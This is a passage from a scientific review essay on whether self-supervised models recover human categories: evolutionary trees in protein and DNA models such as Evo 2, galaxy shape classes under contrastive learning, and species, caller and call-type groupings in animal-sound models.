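Critics have also proposed testing the embeddings by building a tree from them and comparing its branching with the reference tree. Biologists use trees mainly to see which groups share a more recent ancestor, and a correlation between distances can be high even when most of those groupings are wrong.

Suppose six species form two distant groups, P, Q, R and S, T, U, and species in different groups are 20 apart. In the first group, P and Q are 2 apart and R is 3 from both. In the second, S and T are 2 apart and U is 3 from both. Suppose also that a model's embeddings get the large distances right but make P closest to R, and S closest to U. The correlation between the model's distances and the true ones is still 0.998, because nearly all the variation in distance comes from the difference between pairs in the same group and pairs in different groups. But a tree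 built from the embeddings would have only one of its three internal branches right, the one that separates the groups.

The same thing could happen with real species on a larger scale. The 2,400 species in Goodfire's study form almost 2.9 million pairs, but a tree joining them has fewer than 4,800 branches, and a few deep branches affect a huge number of pairs. Arcadia Science (2025) makes a related point about models of biology, drawing on the evolutionary biologist Joseph Felsenstein. In one data set, treating related species as independent changed the apparent statistical power by a factor of about 100.

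The usual score for branching is the normalised Robinson–Foulds distance. Each internal branch splits the species into two sets, so the score counts the splits that appear in only one of the two trees and divides by the total number of splits in both:

$$\mathrm{normRF} = \frac{|S_1 \setminus S_2| + |S_2 \setminus S_1|}{|S_1| + |S_2|}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sets of splits in the two trees. Identical trees score 0 and trees with no split in common score 1. The six-species example scores 4/6, or 0.67. The measure is strict, because moving one species can change many splits. *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) therefore adds less strict measures, including one that checks the branching of every set of four species.

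Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on seven protein models and Evo 2. They built trees from the distances between embeddings using neighbour joining, a standard method that repeatedly links the best-fitting pair of items. They compared these trees with 1,533 trees from published studies (TreeBase) and 9,586 trees of gene families (TreeFam). They also clustered bacterial sequences and measured homogeneity, which is 1 if every cluster contains only one taxonomic group. In the table, which shows a selection of their results, lower scores are better for trees and higher scores are better for clusters.

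| Method | TreeBase | TreeFam | Clusters by class | Clusters by species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (MAFFT and FastTree) | 0.65 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Phyla | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Hamming distance | 0.75 | 0.75 | – | – |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Phyla's network, masked prediction only | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

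Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences differ. On TreeBase it beat every existing model. Ektefaie and colleagues conclude that the models consistently fail to recover evolutionary trees, but this is too strong for TreeFam, where six of the seven protein models beat Hamming distance. Even there, ESM-2 matched only about a third of the branches, while the alignment programs matched about two thirds.

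Ektefaie and colleagues built Phyla to do better. It has only 24 million parameters, takes in a whole set of proteins at once and learns to place them so that any four of them branch correctly. Its tree scores were 5% better than the best existing model's on TreeBase and 13% better on TreeFam, an average of 9%. At the species level, it raised homogeneity from 0.75 to 0.98. Ektefaie and colleagues write that Phyla closes roughly half of the gap to alignment, but by the scores in their table, it closes about a third of the gap between the best existing model and alignment on TreeBase and about a quarter on TreeFam.

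Phyla's training targets came from 3,321 sets of aligned proteins, so the training was not self-supervised. The target for each pair of proteins was based on the share of aligned positions that match, not on a tree, and training on distances from actual trees brought no significant gain. Phyla's success therefore shows that a network can learn to imitate a comparison of aligned sequences, which is a proxy for descent, though a better one than composition.

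The most informative row may be the one for Phyla's network trained only to fill in hidden amino acids. Its clusters matched species far better than ESM-2's, but its trees were worse. Its homogeneity score of 0.95 may overstate the match, because homogeneity is not corrected for chance. Even so, a model can evidently sort sequences by species without getting the branching order right.

These results do not contradict Goodfire's. Ektefaie and colleagues embedded one protein at a time, whereas Goodfire averaged over a sample of the whole genome, which makes it easier to detect statistics that barely show in a single protein. Evo 2's poor scores are also weak evidence of what it represents in whole genomes, because the benchmark consists of proteins and Evo 2 was trained on DNA. Finally, Goodfire scored distances, and a model can score well on distances even when it recovers the branching poorly.

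The two studies also differ in that Goodfire fitted a map to the tree, though this may matter less. An earlier version of the Phyla paper was titled *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning*, while the published title limits the claim to "standard usage", which leaves room for a fitted map like Goodfire's. But when Ektefaie and colleagues trained ESM-2's embeddings further with Phyla's objective, they saw no meaningful improvement.

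### The taxonomy in the training text

The finished versions of Evo 2 were trained with taxonomic labels, although people often describe the tree-of-life result as a discovery by a model that had none. During midtraining, Brixi and colleagues inserted a tag every 131,000 letters in bacterial and archaeal genomes, giving the organism's full classification from domain to species. The tag for *E. coli* begins with Bacteria, Pseudomonadota and Gammaproteobacteria. Viral sequences from one database also began with a tag.

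The researchers did not train Evo 2 to predict the tags. If $T$ is the set of positions that tags occupy, and other adjustments are left aside, the midtraining loss for a sequence is

$$-\sum_{i \notin T} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The sum skips the tags, so training doesn't reward the model for predicting a lineage correctly. But the earlier letters $x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}$ include any earlier tags. A tag that reads Gammaproteobacteria narrows down which letters and genes are likely to follow, so training rewards the model for using it. That was the purpose of the tags, and Arc Institute's software page, *Evo 2*, has a notebook showing how to prompt the model with them.

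Evo 2 therefore received taxonomy as an input, though never as a target. Its training data overlapped closely with Goodfire's test, because GTDB supplied the bacterial genomes, the classification in the tags and the tree used for scoring. Species from the same class shared part of their tags, which could have led the model to represent them similarly even when it later received DNA without tags.

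Tags left in the test DNA pose a more direct risk, because they would give away the answer. About 3% of random 4,000-letter stretches of the midtraining data would contain a tag. The ARENA team took its sequences from that data because the tags made each species easy to identify, and it recognised this risk. But the team describes the tags both as embedded in these sequences and as absent from them, so it is unclear whether it removed them.

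The tags give nested groups but no branch lengths, so they can't by themselves account for a correlation of 0.98 with distances on the tree. Researchers could measure the tags' effect because Arc also offers a 7-billion-parameter version with the 8,192-letter limit used in pretraining, before the tags were introduced. If that version gave similar correlations on the same species, the tags would not be responsible, and the *k*-mer baseline would be the main test left.

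## Galaxies: shape classes and the human choices inside label-free training

Astronomers classify galaxies by their appearance in images, and self-supervised models learn from the same kind of image. In the most common method, researchers make two altered copies of each image and train a model to treat them as the same galaxy. The model learns to ignore whatever the researchers alter, such as orientation or colour, so human judgement shapes the training even though it uses no labels. With a few thousand labels then added, these models sort galaxies into the human classes accurately. Without labels, clustering programs have broadly separated smooth galaxies from those with visible structure, but have mostly mixed the finer classes together.

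### How people classify galaxies

In 1926 the astronomer Edwin Hubble divided most galaxies into two kinds. Ellipticals are smooth and round or oval, while spirals have a flat disk with arms and usually a central bulge. He later added lenticulars, which have a disk but no arms. Astronomers call ellipticals and lenticulars "early-type" and spirals "late-type", although Hubble did not mean that one turns into the other.

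Hubble also ordered the spirals from Sa to Sc by the size of the bulge, the tightness of the arms and how distinct the arms are. An Sa galaxy should have a large bulge and tight, smooth arms. Masters, Lintott and colleagues (2019), in *Galaxy Zoo*, found at best a weak link between bulge size and arm tightness, because galaxies with small bulges can have either tight or loose arms. *Galaxy Zoo Builder* (2021) reports no correlation. Most astronomers now assign the letters by bulge size alone, so the meaning of the labels has changed over time.

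The Galaxy Zoo website replaces expert judgement with simple questions for volunteers. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013) reports that 83,943 people made 16.3 million classifications in the project's second version, with a median of 44 for each galaxy in the main sample. The first question asks whether the galaxy is smooth or shows features or a disk. People who choose "smooth" then say how round the galaxy is, and people who see features answer questions about bars, arms and the bulge. If 32 of 40 volunteers see features, the galaxy's label for that answer is 0.8, before the organisers adjust for unreliable voters.

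These votes do not force a galaxy into one of Hubble's classes, but the organisers still decide which answers volunteers can give. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) describes how the organisers cut the bulge question from four answers to three for a newer set of images and added a separate question about mergers.

People defined galaxy classes by looking at images, whereas many cell types came from clustering programs. The models receive the same information people used, so a match between a model's groups and these classes shows only that the model and people respond to similar patterns in a picture. Evidence that the classes mark physical differences has to come from other measurements.

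### Do the classes mark physical differences?

The broad division of galaxies by shape, into early types (ellipticals and lenticulars) and spirals, matches physical differences between them. Cappellari (2025), in *Early-Type Galaxies*, notes that early-type galaxies have less gas, form fewer stars and are generally older and redder than spirals. The match is imperfect, since some spirals are red and some ellipticals are blue.

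The line between ellipticals and lenticulars has much less physical support. By splitting a galaxy's light into a spectrum at many points, astronomers can measure how its stars move and calculate a spin parameter:

$$\lambda_R = \frac{\sum_i F_i R_i |V_i|}{\sum_i F_i R_i \sqrt{V_i^2 + \sigma_i^2}}$$

At each point $i$, $F_i$ is the brightness, $R_i$ the distance from the centre, $V_i$ the average speed of the stars towards or away from us, and $\sigma_i$ the spread of their speeds. If $V$ is 200 km/s and $\sigma$ is 100 km/s everywhere, the stars mostly circle in the same direction and $\lambda_R$ is 0.89. If $V$ is 30 km/s and $\sigma$ is 250 km/s, the stars mostly move at random and $\lambda_R$ is 0.12.

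Astronomers used such measurements to divide early-type galaxies into fast and slow rotators. *The Atlas3D project* (2011) reports that only 23 of 68 galaxies classed as elliptical were slow rotators. Most of the others were disks misclassified as ellipticals, an easy mistake because a disk without arms looks round face-on. Whether a galaxy is labeled "elliptical" therefore depends partly on our viewing angle.

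Cappellari considers fast and slow rotators the more meaningful classes. Slow rotators are mostly very massive and live in the densest parts of galaxy clusters, while fast rotators form a continuous sequence with spirals. If this is right, the sharpest division splits the ellipticals and is hard to see in images. In *Morphology-spin connection in the SAMI Galaxy Survey*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the spin of 1,031 galaxies from how much of each galaxy's light comes from the bulge and how flattened it looks, both of which are visible in images. The predictions had a scatter of about 0.12 overall but were poor for slow rotators. A model trained only on images might do better by using other visual clues, but it could also miss this division and still match the human classes.

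### What the alterations tell the model to ignore

In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Astronomical Images*, Hayat, Stein and colleagues (2020) trained an early contrastive model on about 1.2 million galaxy images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which also supplied the images for Galaxy Zoo 2. The computer makes two copies of each image and alters each at random. A network turns each copy into an embedding of 2,048 numbers, and a small second network reduces this to 128. The contrastive loss compares the first copy's output with the second's and with about 62,000 stored outputs from other images.

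The loss treats every galaxy as its own class. It counts two different spirals as a mismatch, just as it does a spiral and an elliptical, so no part of the training directly rewards grouping galaxies. Spirals can still end up close together, because a network that detects arms will tend to give similar outputs for images that contain them.

The alterations determine which clues the network can use to find the partner. The table compares the alterations used by Hayat and colleagues with a more recent set from *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

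| Alteration | What the model learns to ignore | Hayat and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Direction the galaxy points on the sky | Any angle | Quarter turns |
| Mirror image | Direction in which the arms wind | No | Yes |
| Shift and crop | Exact position in the frame | Yes | Yes |
| Added noise | Noise from the instrument | Yes | No |
| Blur | Sharpness of the image | Tested | No |
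| Reddening | Dust in our own galaxy | Yes | No |
| Free colour change | Colour | No | Yes, for 80% of copies |
| Conversion to grey | Colour | No | Yes, for 20% of copies |

Hayat and colleagues checked that the training had the intended effect by rotating images of ten galaxies in steps of 45 degrees. The rotated copies of each galaxy scattered widely on a two-dimensional map made from the raw pixels, but stayed close together on one made from the embeddings.

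Rotating the images is hard to object to, because the direction a galaxy points on the sky depends on where we are and not on the galaxy. *Morphological Image Similarity Search on the ALMA Science Archive Query Interface* (2025) counts such built-in knowledge as an advantage. Other choices depend more on what the researchers want to find. According to *astromorph* (2026), an alteration should leave the object the same type. This is sensible advice, but following it requires a view of what the types are. The review *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) calls the assumption that an alteration leaves the target unchanged "itself a modelling choice".

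Researchers can also use labels to choose the alterations. Hayat and colleagues compared several combinations by training each resulting model further, with labels, to estimate redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance. Added noise helped most and blur least, and the best combination left out blur. The labels were measured redshifts rather than human classes, but they still influenced a stage of training that is supposed to need no labels.

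### A worked example with colour

Suppose the network has to find a galaxy's partner among 100 candidates. The candidates come in ten shades from blue to red, with five spirals and five ellipticals in each shade. If the network narrows the choice to $n$ candidates but cannot tell those apart, the contrastive loss is about $\log n$.

| What the network can recognise | Loss if colour is left alone | Loss if colour changes at random |
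|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Shape | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Colour | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Both | 1.61 | 3.91 |

If the researchers leave the colours unchanged, recognising colour lowers the loss by 2.30, but recognising shape lowers it by only 0.69. Training therefore favours colour, and a clustering program that later divides the embeddings into two groups may well separate red galaxies from blue ones. If the researchers change the colours at random, colour no longer helps the model find the partner, and the same program, applied to the same galaxies, is more likely to separate spirals from ellipticals.

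Keeping colour intact or changing it during training affects which differences between galaxies a model learns. Colour reflects the ages of a galaxy's stars, so a model that ignores it loses a real physical difference. Hayat and colleagues kept colour mostly intact because it helps to estimate redshift. Huang and colleagues changed it freely because they wanted shape classes. They would have had good reason to preserve colour if astronomers had traditionally classified galaxies by it.

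Colour did not explain how well Hayat and colleagues' model predicted the Galaxy Zoo votes. The results hardly changed when they rescaled each colour band separately, which removes much of the colour information. But that test used classifiers trained on labels, which can learn to ignore colour even when it dominates the distances between embeddings. Researchers could test colour's effect on grouping directly by training the same network with and without colour changes, clustering both sets of embeddings, and checking which groups appear in both.

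### Needing fewer labels is different from finding the classes

The best known result from Hayat and colleagues concerns Galaxy Zoo's first question, whether a galaxy is smooth or has features. They trained their self-supervised network further on volunteers' votes, and a network trained on votes alone needed about 16 times as many labels to do as well. The advantage was smaller for redshift, where a network trained only on labels needed two to four times as many. With 65,000 labels, the two kinds of network scored similarly on the Galaxy Zoo question. The Galaxy Zoo scores cover only galaxies on which at least about 80% of the vote agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases.

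Huang and colleagues used the same approach to make a catalogue of 310,583 galaxies. They trained a network on 305,583 unlabelled images, froze it, and fitted a classifier with 4,000 of their 5,000 labelled images. The classifier put 90.5% of the remaining 1,000 in the correct class out of five. With only 500 labels for training, it would still have been right about 84% of the time. The same network design trained from scratch on the 4,000 labelled images was right only about 40% of the time. That gap probably overstates the benefit of pretraining, because the training from scratch was unstable and used the pretrained network's settings rather than settings chosen for it.

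As with probes on protein models, these results show that the embeddings contain the information needed to tell the classes apart, not that the model divided galaxies into those classes. Suppose an embedding records ten yes-or-no properties equally clearly, such as whether a galaxy has arms, whether it is red and whether it has a close neighbour. A few hundred labels would be enough to train a classifier on any of them, but nothing in the embedding would mark that property as the one that defines a galaxy's type. Hayat and colleagues' network also needed fewer labels to predict redshift, but that does not mean it had discovered redshift classes.

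Accuracy in predicting human labels is also weak evidence that a class is physical. In Huang and colleagues' test, the F1 score was 0.96 for ellipticals and 0.95 for lenticulars, the two classes that depend heavily on viewing angle. The classifier learned to apply the human distinction very well, including any flaws in it.

Mohale and Lochner (2024), in *Enabling Unsupervised Discovery in Astronomical Images through Self-Supervised Representations*, used one model both to classify galaxies with labels and to cluster them without labels. They tested it on galaxies that volunteers had clearly identified as round ellipticals, spirals or edge-on disks. A simple program that classified each galaxy by its five nearest labelled neighbours was right about 95% of the time. They also clustered all the galaxies without labels, then looked at some members of each cluster to name it. This put 77% of the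 same test set in a cluster with the right name. The gap would probably be wider for classes that are harder to tell apart than these three.

Their model also relied indirectly on human labels, because they started from a network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled everyday photographs. Starting from this network instead of random weights raised the initial accuracy by 13% and gave a higher peak accuracy after the same amount of training.

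### What clustering found without labels

Three studies let a program group galaxies and compared the groups with human classes. Only Mohale and Lochner used paired alterations. In *Beyond the Hubble Sequence*, Cheng, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2020) trained a network to compress and rebuild images. In *Galaxy morphological classification in deep-wide surveys via unsupervised machine learning*, Martin, Kaviraj and colleagues (2019) described small patches of each image with a fixed formula instead of a trained network.

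| Study | Groups | What set the number | How groups got their names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues | 160 | The researchers' choice | The researchers looked at 20 galaxies from each |
| Cheng and colleagues | 27 | A stopping rule based on rotated images | Comparison with existing Hubble labels |
| Mohale and Lochner | 20 | The researchers' choice, after viewing a map | The researchers looked at examples and checked volunteers' votes |

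Martin and colleagues call their choice of 160 groups arbitrary. The groups were not well separated, with an average silhouette score of 0.26. The researchers themselves then merged the groups into Hubble's types by naming each one elliptical, spiral, or an intermediate class of lenticulars and early spirals. Human classes had also influenced the formula for describing patches. In earlier work, the method's developers had tried several formulas and found that this one best separated early from late types, as judged by experts.

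Cheng and colleagues let their program split the galaxies further until the differences between groups were about as small as those produced by rotating images. None of the 27 groups consisted mainly of ellipticals or mainly of early spirals. The two largest, with a third of the galaxies, mixed ellipticals with lenticulars. The researchers attribute this to the vagueness of the human classes, not to their method. The evidence from stellar motions supports them on ellipticals and lenticulars, but the images were also fairly blurred and in a single colour band, which would make subtle distinctions harder to find.

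When Cheng and colleagues forced the program to make only two groups, one held mostly smooth galaxies and the other mostly galaxies with visible structure. On a realistic mix of galaxies, these groups matched the early and late types for 87% of galaxies, though calling every galaxy late-type would already have scored 77.3%. The training also rewarded the network for producing two well-separated groups, so it is unsurprising that two groups emerged, but the reward did not specify which two. The program could have separated large galaxies from small ones, or bright from faint, but its groups came close to Hubble's oldest division. This is the best evidence from these studies that the division is easy to find without being told about it.

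Cheng and colleagues' groups also tracked physical properties. Galaxies in the largest group, of ellipticals and lenticulars, typically had about 37 times as much mass in stars as those in one group of irregular galaxies, and they were much redder. The network had only single-band images, so it could not have sorted galaxies by colour directly, and the match shows that shape carries information about a galaxy's stars. Cheng and colleagues call their groups more physically meaningful than any visual classes, but the groups' averages mostly follow the same trends as Hubble's types. Dividing a trend into 27 groups instead of five will produce intermediate averages whether or not the groups are natural.

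The similar result from Martin and colleagues is weaker. Their three named types differed in mass, colour and star formation as expected, though with large overlaps. But the program received brightness in five colour bands, and the estimates of mass and star formation came from the same data, so some agreement was built in.

A model can easily find structure that has nothing to do with galaxies. Eight of Mohale and Lochner's 20 groups consisted mostly of image artefacts, many of which the researchers had introduced when cropping the pictures. Other groups seemed to reflect how far an image was zoomed out or whether another object lay nearby. Two groups mixed disks seen edge-on with long, thin ellipticals. Rotating the training images can teach a model to ignore which way a galaxy points, but altering a flat image cannot show the same galaxy from the side. Viewing angle therefore still affects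 the embeddings, as it does the human classes.

### Other choices that enter without labels

The choice of objects affects which groups can appear. Cheng and colleagues first trained on a set with equal numbers of each human-defined type, so that common types would not dominate. One of the resulting groups was mainly lenticulars, and others were mainly irregular galaxies. With a realistic mix of types, the program again found 27 groups, but none was clearly lenticular or irregular. Huang and colleagues used only bright galaxies because their shapes are more obvious. This makes sense for testing a method, but it favours agreement with classes that people defined from galaxies they could see clearly.

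Researchers must also decide how to turn measured light into an image. The centre of a galaxy can be a thousand times brighter than its edge, so they usually compress the range of brightness. The common arcsinh function turns values of 1 and 1,000 into 0.88 and 7.6, which makes faint outer structure much easier to detect. *Contrastive learning of extragalactic stellar streams* (2026) compares this function with another because the choice may affect what the model learns. Cropping also matters, as Huang and colleagues got about 83% accuracy with images 101 pixels wide and 91% with images 64 pixels wide. They kept the size whose results agreed best with human labels.

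Models that fill in missing patches or predict patches in sequence do not need altered pairs, so they avoid the choice of what to ignore. But their developers still have to choose the patch size and, for prediction in sequence, the patch order, just as scGPT's developers had to choose how many bins to use for gene activity. Assumptions can also be built into the network itself. *ERGO-ML* (2026) uses a network designed to handle mirror images and rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees consistently, whatever the training data contain.

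Human classes can influence training even when none of these choices explicitly uses them. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for JWST Galaxy Images and Low Resolution Spectra* (2026) adopted one training setup for its James Webb Space Telescope model because it was stable and improved a probe's predictions of galaxy shape. This influence is much less direct than that of the taxonomic tags Evo 2's developers put in the training text. But if researchers try many settings and keep those whose models best predict the human classes, the final model will match these classes better than a typical label-free model would.

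## Animal sounds: species, individuals and call types

Researchers compare what models of animal sound learn with labels for the species that made a sound, the individual that made it, and the type of call. Species and individuals exist whether or not anyone records them, but people usually define call types by listening to the calls or looking at their spectrograms. Models trained without these labels have recovered all three to some extent. But when researchers trained a network on the ultrasonic calls of mice, they found a continuum rather than the separate types into which earlier studies had sorted the calls.

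### What each label depends on

Biologists define species mostly by ancestry, anatomy and which animals breed with each other. A model that groups sounds by species has matched categories based largely on evidence other than sound, so this is a more independent test than Pfam families or most cell types. The label on a particular recording can be less independent, because much of the training audio comes from websites such as Xeno-Canto, where volunteers upload recordings and may identify a bird in dense forest by its song alone.

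Researchers can often establish which animal made a call by recording one animal at a time. But recordings of different animals then also differ in session, background noise and distance from the microphone. A model could recognise the session instead of the animal, just as Geneformer grouped pancreas cells by source.

Call types depend most on human judgement. *Feature Representations for Automatic Meerkat Vocalization Classification* (Ben Mahmoud, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers recognise about 30 types of meerkat call, and that experts assign them mainly by ear and sometimes disagree. Other researchers sort calls from spectrograms, which are images of sound with time on the horizontal axis, frequency on the vertical axis and loudness shown as brightness.

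Human hearing also influences what the models receive. Many audio models use sound sampled 16,000 times per second, which removes all frequencies above 8,000 Hz. The ultrasonic calls of mice are far above that limit, so these models cannot detect them.

### Species

In *Finding, visualizing, and quantifying latent structure across diverse animal vocal repertoires*, Sainburg, Thielk and Gentner (2020) looked for categories in 19 data sets containing more than 3 million sounds from 29 species. They turned each sound into a spectrogram and mapped the spectrograms with UMAP. UMAP uses no labels, but it is not a self-supervised model because it does not learn to predict anything. Calls from 11 North American bird species grouped by species with a silhouette score of 0.377. Echolocation clicks from two species of beaked whale, also grouped by species, scored 0.401.

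These scores come from the UMAP maps, and UMAP exaggerates separation. The whale clicks scored only 0.066 when the researchers compared their frequency content without UMAP.

Kather, Ghani and Stowell (2025) avoided this problem in *Clustering and novel class recognition* by also scoring the original embeddings. They tested 15 audio models on 11 classes of bird sound from coffee farms in Colombia and Costa Rica and 18 classes of frog sound from Brazil. The models had not trained on any of these classes. They gave the clustering program the correct number of classes. The table shows the average scores. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is 0 at chance. The neighbour test classified each sound by its 15 nearest labelled neighbours.

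| Test | Label-trained models | Self-supervised models |
|---|---|---|
| Bird clusters (AMI) | 0.418 | 0.256 |
| Frog clusters (AMI) | 0.488 | 0.414 |
| Bird neighbours (accuracy) | 0.695 | 0.617 |
| Frog neighbours (accuracy) | 0.668 | 0.682 |

The self-supervised models grouped sounds by species better than chance, but the study had no simple acoustic baseline, so it is unclear how much of this came from training. Kather and colleagues list all but one of these models as fine-tuned after self-supervised training. The exception, a version of Animal2vec trained on birds, did poorly on the bird sounds.

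### How AVES chose its unlabelled audio

Hagiwara (2022) built AVES, the best-known self-supervised model of animal sound, at the Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that studies animal communication. Each moment of sound was first described with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a short summary of its frequencies on a scale modelled on human hearing. A clustering program sorted these summaries into 200 groups. Some moments were then hidden from the network, which learned to predict their groups. For a second round of training, Hagiwara clustered the network's embeddings and used the new groups as targets.

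Hagiwara calls the training purely self-supervised, apart from the choice of which clips to include. For the main version, AVES-bio, Hagiwara used labels to make that choice, taking clips with animal tags from AudioSet and VGGSound, two large collections of tagged sound. The network was not trained to predict the tags.

Selecting clips of animal sounds made little difference to AVES's performance. A control version, AVES-nonbio, replaced the 360 hours of animal clips with 360 hours of randomly chosen ones. It scored 61.3, compared with 61.4 for AVES-bio, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. However, random clips can include animals, and both versions also trained on the same 153 hours of general sound, so the comparison doesn't show that AVES could do without animal audio entirely.

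Hagiwara measured these scores after further training with labels, so they are weak evidence of how AVES grouped sounds by itself. The scores also depended heavily on the task, as did AVES-bio's lead over a standard classifier without a pretrained network. AVES-bio identified marine mammal species with an accuracy of 0.879, compared with 0.870 for the classifier. With 264 bird species, AVES-bio scored 0.598 and the classifier 0.139.

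*Introducing BirdAVES* (Hagiwara, 2024) reported that a version of AVES trained for birds improved on the original by more than 20% on bird tasks. The organisation's more recent *AVEX* (Miron, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) includes models trained first by self-supervision and then on labels.

### Why label-trained models still lead

Van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) trained Google DeepMind's Perch 2.0 mainly on species labels, using 1.5 million recordings covering 14,597 species. On BEANS, a set of tests covering many kinds of animal, a linear probe on Perch's embeddings had an average accuracy of 0.839. AVES-bio scored 0.817, even though nearly the whole network had been retrained for each task. The Perch researchers also tried several self-supervised methods, and none consistently beat training on labels.

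One likely reason is the amount of data. A leading self-supervised image model was trained on 142 million pictures, about a hundred times the number of recordings in the main animal-sound collections. Liu, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked Autoencoders with Limited Data* that the amount of training data mattered more than the design of the self-supervised task.

Training on labels also helps Perch with species it did not train on. Its training data included almost no marine mammals, yet Burns, Harrell and colleagues (2025), in *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks*, found that it generally beat AVES-bio and BirdAVES on underwater tasks when labelled examples were scarce. Learning to separate thousands of bird species seems to help a network detect differences that also separate whales. By contrast, training scCello on cell type labels helped much less with new cell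 types.

Some of Perch's lead may come from how researchers read the embeddings. *Multi-layer attentive probing improves transfer of audio representations for bioacoustics* (Miron, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) raised most models' scores on BEANS by about 0.08 by using all of a network's layers instead of only the last. Self-supervised models also scored higher with a probe that gives more weight to informative moments in a recording. But this probe has 2.4 million trainable parameters, compared with about 38,000 for a linear probe on the last layer, so it may learn more of the classification itself.

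### Individual callers

Sainburg and colleagues also mapped calls from individuals of four species. Zebra finch and macaque calls grouped clearly by caller, with silhouette scores of 0.615 and 0.378. Fruit bat calls scored −0.078 and marmoset calls −0.062. Both were still above chance, but the marmosets' calls lay along a single continuum on which the callers overlapped.

A model trained only on human speech can identify individual marmosets from their calls. In *Can Self-Supervised Neural Representations Pre-Trained on Human Speech distinguish Animal Callers?*, Sarkar and Magimai.-Doss (2023) gave 11 self-supervised speech models 72,921 calls from ten infant marmosets. They left the models unchanged and trained classifiers on the labeled embeddings, combining about 50 calls into each training example.

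The best type of classifier scored between 73% and 79%, depending on the speech model. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks an example from the right caller above one from another caller, so guessing gives 50%. A linear classifier reached only 63% to 66%, and distances between calls from one animal were not always smaller than distances between calls from different animals. The speech models therefore retained information about the caller but did not group the calls by caller. The study had no simple acoustic baseline.

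In *Neural Representations, Natural Connections*, Arias-Vergara, Hauer and colleagues (2026) tested 15 unchanged models on four species. Where possible, they kept each recording session entirely in either the training set or the test set. The table shows the average share of each animal's calls that a linear classifier assigned correctly. Wav2vec 2.0 was trained only on speech, while AVES2-bio is one of the newer animal models.

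| Species | Callers | Chance | MFCCs | Wav2vec 2.0 | AVES2-bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock hyrax | 16 | 0.06 | 0.328 | 0.408 | 0.474 |
| Zebra finch | 33 | 0.03 | 0.455 | 0.530 | 0.468 |
| Little owl | 16 | 0.06 | 0.649 | 0.725 | 0.745 |
| Marmoset | 10 | 0.10 | 0.261 | 0.421 | 0.415 |

Across these four tests and three on call types, the best speech model significantly outperformed the best animal model three times and was never significantly worse. Those three results were due almost entirely to Whisper, which learned from human transcripts and so was not self-supervised.

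Some of the apparent skill came from recognising recording sessions. Thirteen of the finches had too few sessions to separate, and Whisper identified 81% of their calls but only 44% of those from the other 20 birds. Owl scores fell by 0.19 to 0.37 when the researchers separated the recordings properly. The hyrax results hardly changed, and the marmoset sessions were already separate, so session recognition does not explain either result.

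### What success without any animal training means

This is partly because the task is fairly easy. MFCCs involve no training, yet they identified callers far better than chance in every species. They did even better on call types, scoring 0.873 for three kinds of hyrax sound, compared with 0.939 for the best speech model. An untrained network might also close some of the remaining gap.

Shared vocal mechanics might explain more. Van Merriënboer and colleagues suggest that land vertebrates produce sound in similar ways, which would help a model trained on some species work on others. A speech model might then identify an individual marmoset by the same kinds of cue that distinguish human voices. But Arias-Vergara and colleagues found that the final outputs of models built to recognise human speakers performed worse than MFCCs in 26 of 28 comparisons, which suggests that cues to human identity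 do not carry over directly.

The results fit better with general acoustic structure, meaning patterns such as changes in loudness and pitch that occur in nearly any sound. The early layers of speech models, which stay closer to the raw sound, usually work best on animal sounds. In Ben Mahmoud and colleagues' test of nine meerkat call types, wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.71 from its first transformer layer and 0.35 from its last. A model trained on general audio also identified the owls better than any speech or animal model.

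Some of these general patterns do not reflect the animal. In *Beyond task performance*, Nolasco, Cauzinille and colleagues (2026) measured how well embeddings from several models predicted standard acoustic features. Loudness was the easiest to predict, with 76% of its variation explained, and pitch was the hardest, with 33%. Loudness depends partly on how far the animal is from the microphone, so it could help a model recognise recording conditions.

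A model trained without marmoset recordings cannot have learned marmoset categories during training. A classifier trained on labels can still use the model's representations to tell callers apart, which shows that a general description of sound preserves the differences between them. This is some evidence that many kinds of learner could detect those differences.

### Do call types form clusters?

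Call types are the hardest labels to justify, because neither ancestry nor a record of who was calling can show where one type ends. Sainburg and colleagues therefore compared how clustered the sounds of different species were. On their maps, zebra finch syllables fell into several separate groups, mouse calls formed one mass and gibbon calls were in between. Across 289 individuals, songbirds' sounds were significantly more clustered than mammals', although recording conditions ranged from single birds in soundproof rooms to groups of wild animals.

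In *Low-dimensional learned feature spaces quantify individual and group differences in vocal repertoires*, Goffinet, Brudner and colleagues (2021) trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, on spectrograms of mouse and finch syllables. The network reduced each spectrogram from 16,384 pixels to 32 numbers, but effectively used only five to seven of them. The researchers compared 14,270 syllables from one male zebra finch with 17,400 from one male mouse.

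The finch's syllables formed clear clusters, but the mouse's formed a nearly continuous mass. Types assigned by MUPET, a program that other researchers had used to sort mouse calls, covered roughly different parts of this mass but ran into one another. Because a map can mislead, Goffinet and colleagues also ran three tests on the full embeddings:

- They compared the silhouette scores with those of random points from a single cloud of the same overall shape. The mouse calls were slightly more clustered than the random points, but much closer to them than to the finch syllables.
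- They fitted clusters separately to different parts of the data. The finch syllables fell into the same six clusters almost every time, but the mouse clusters became much less consistent once there were more than two.
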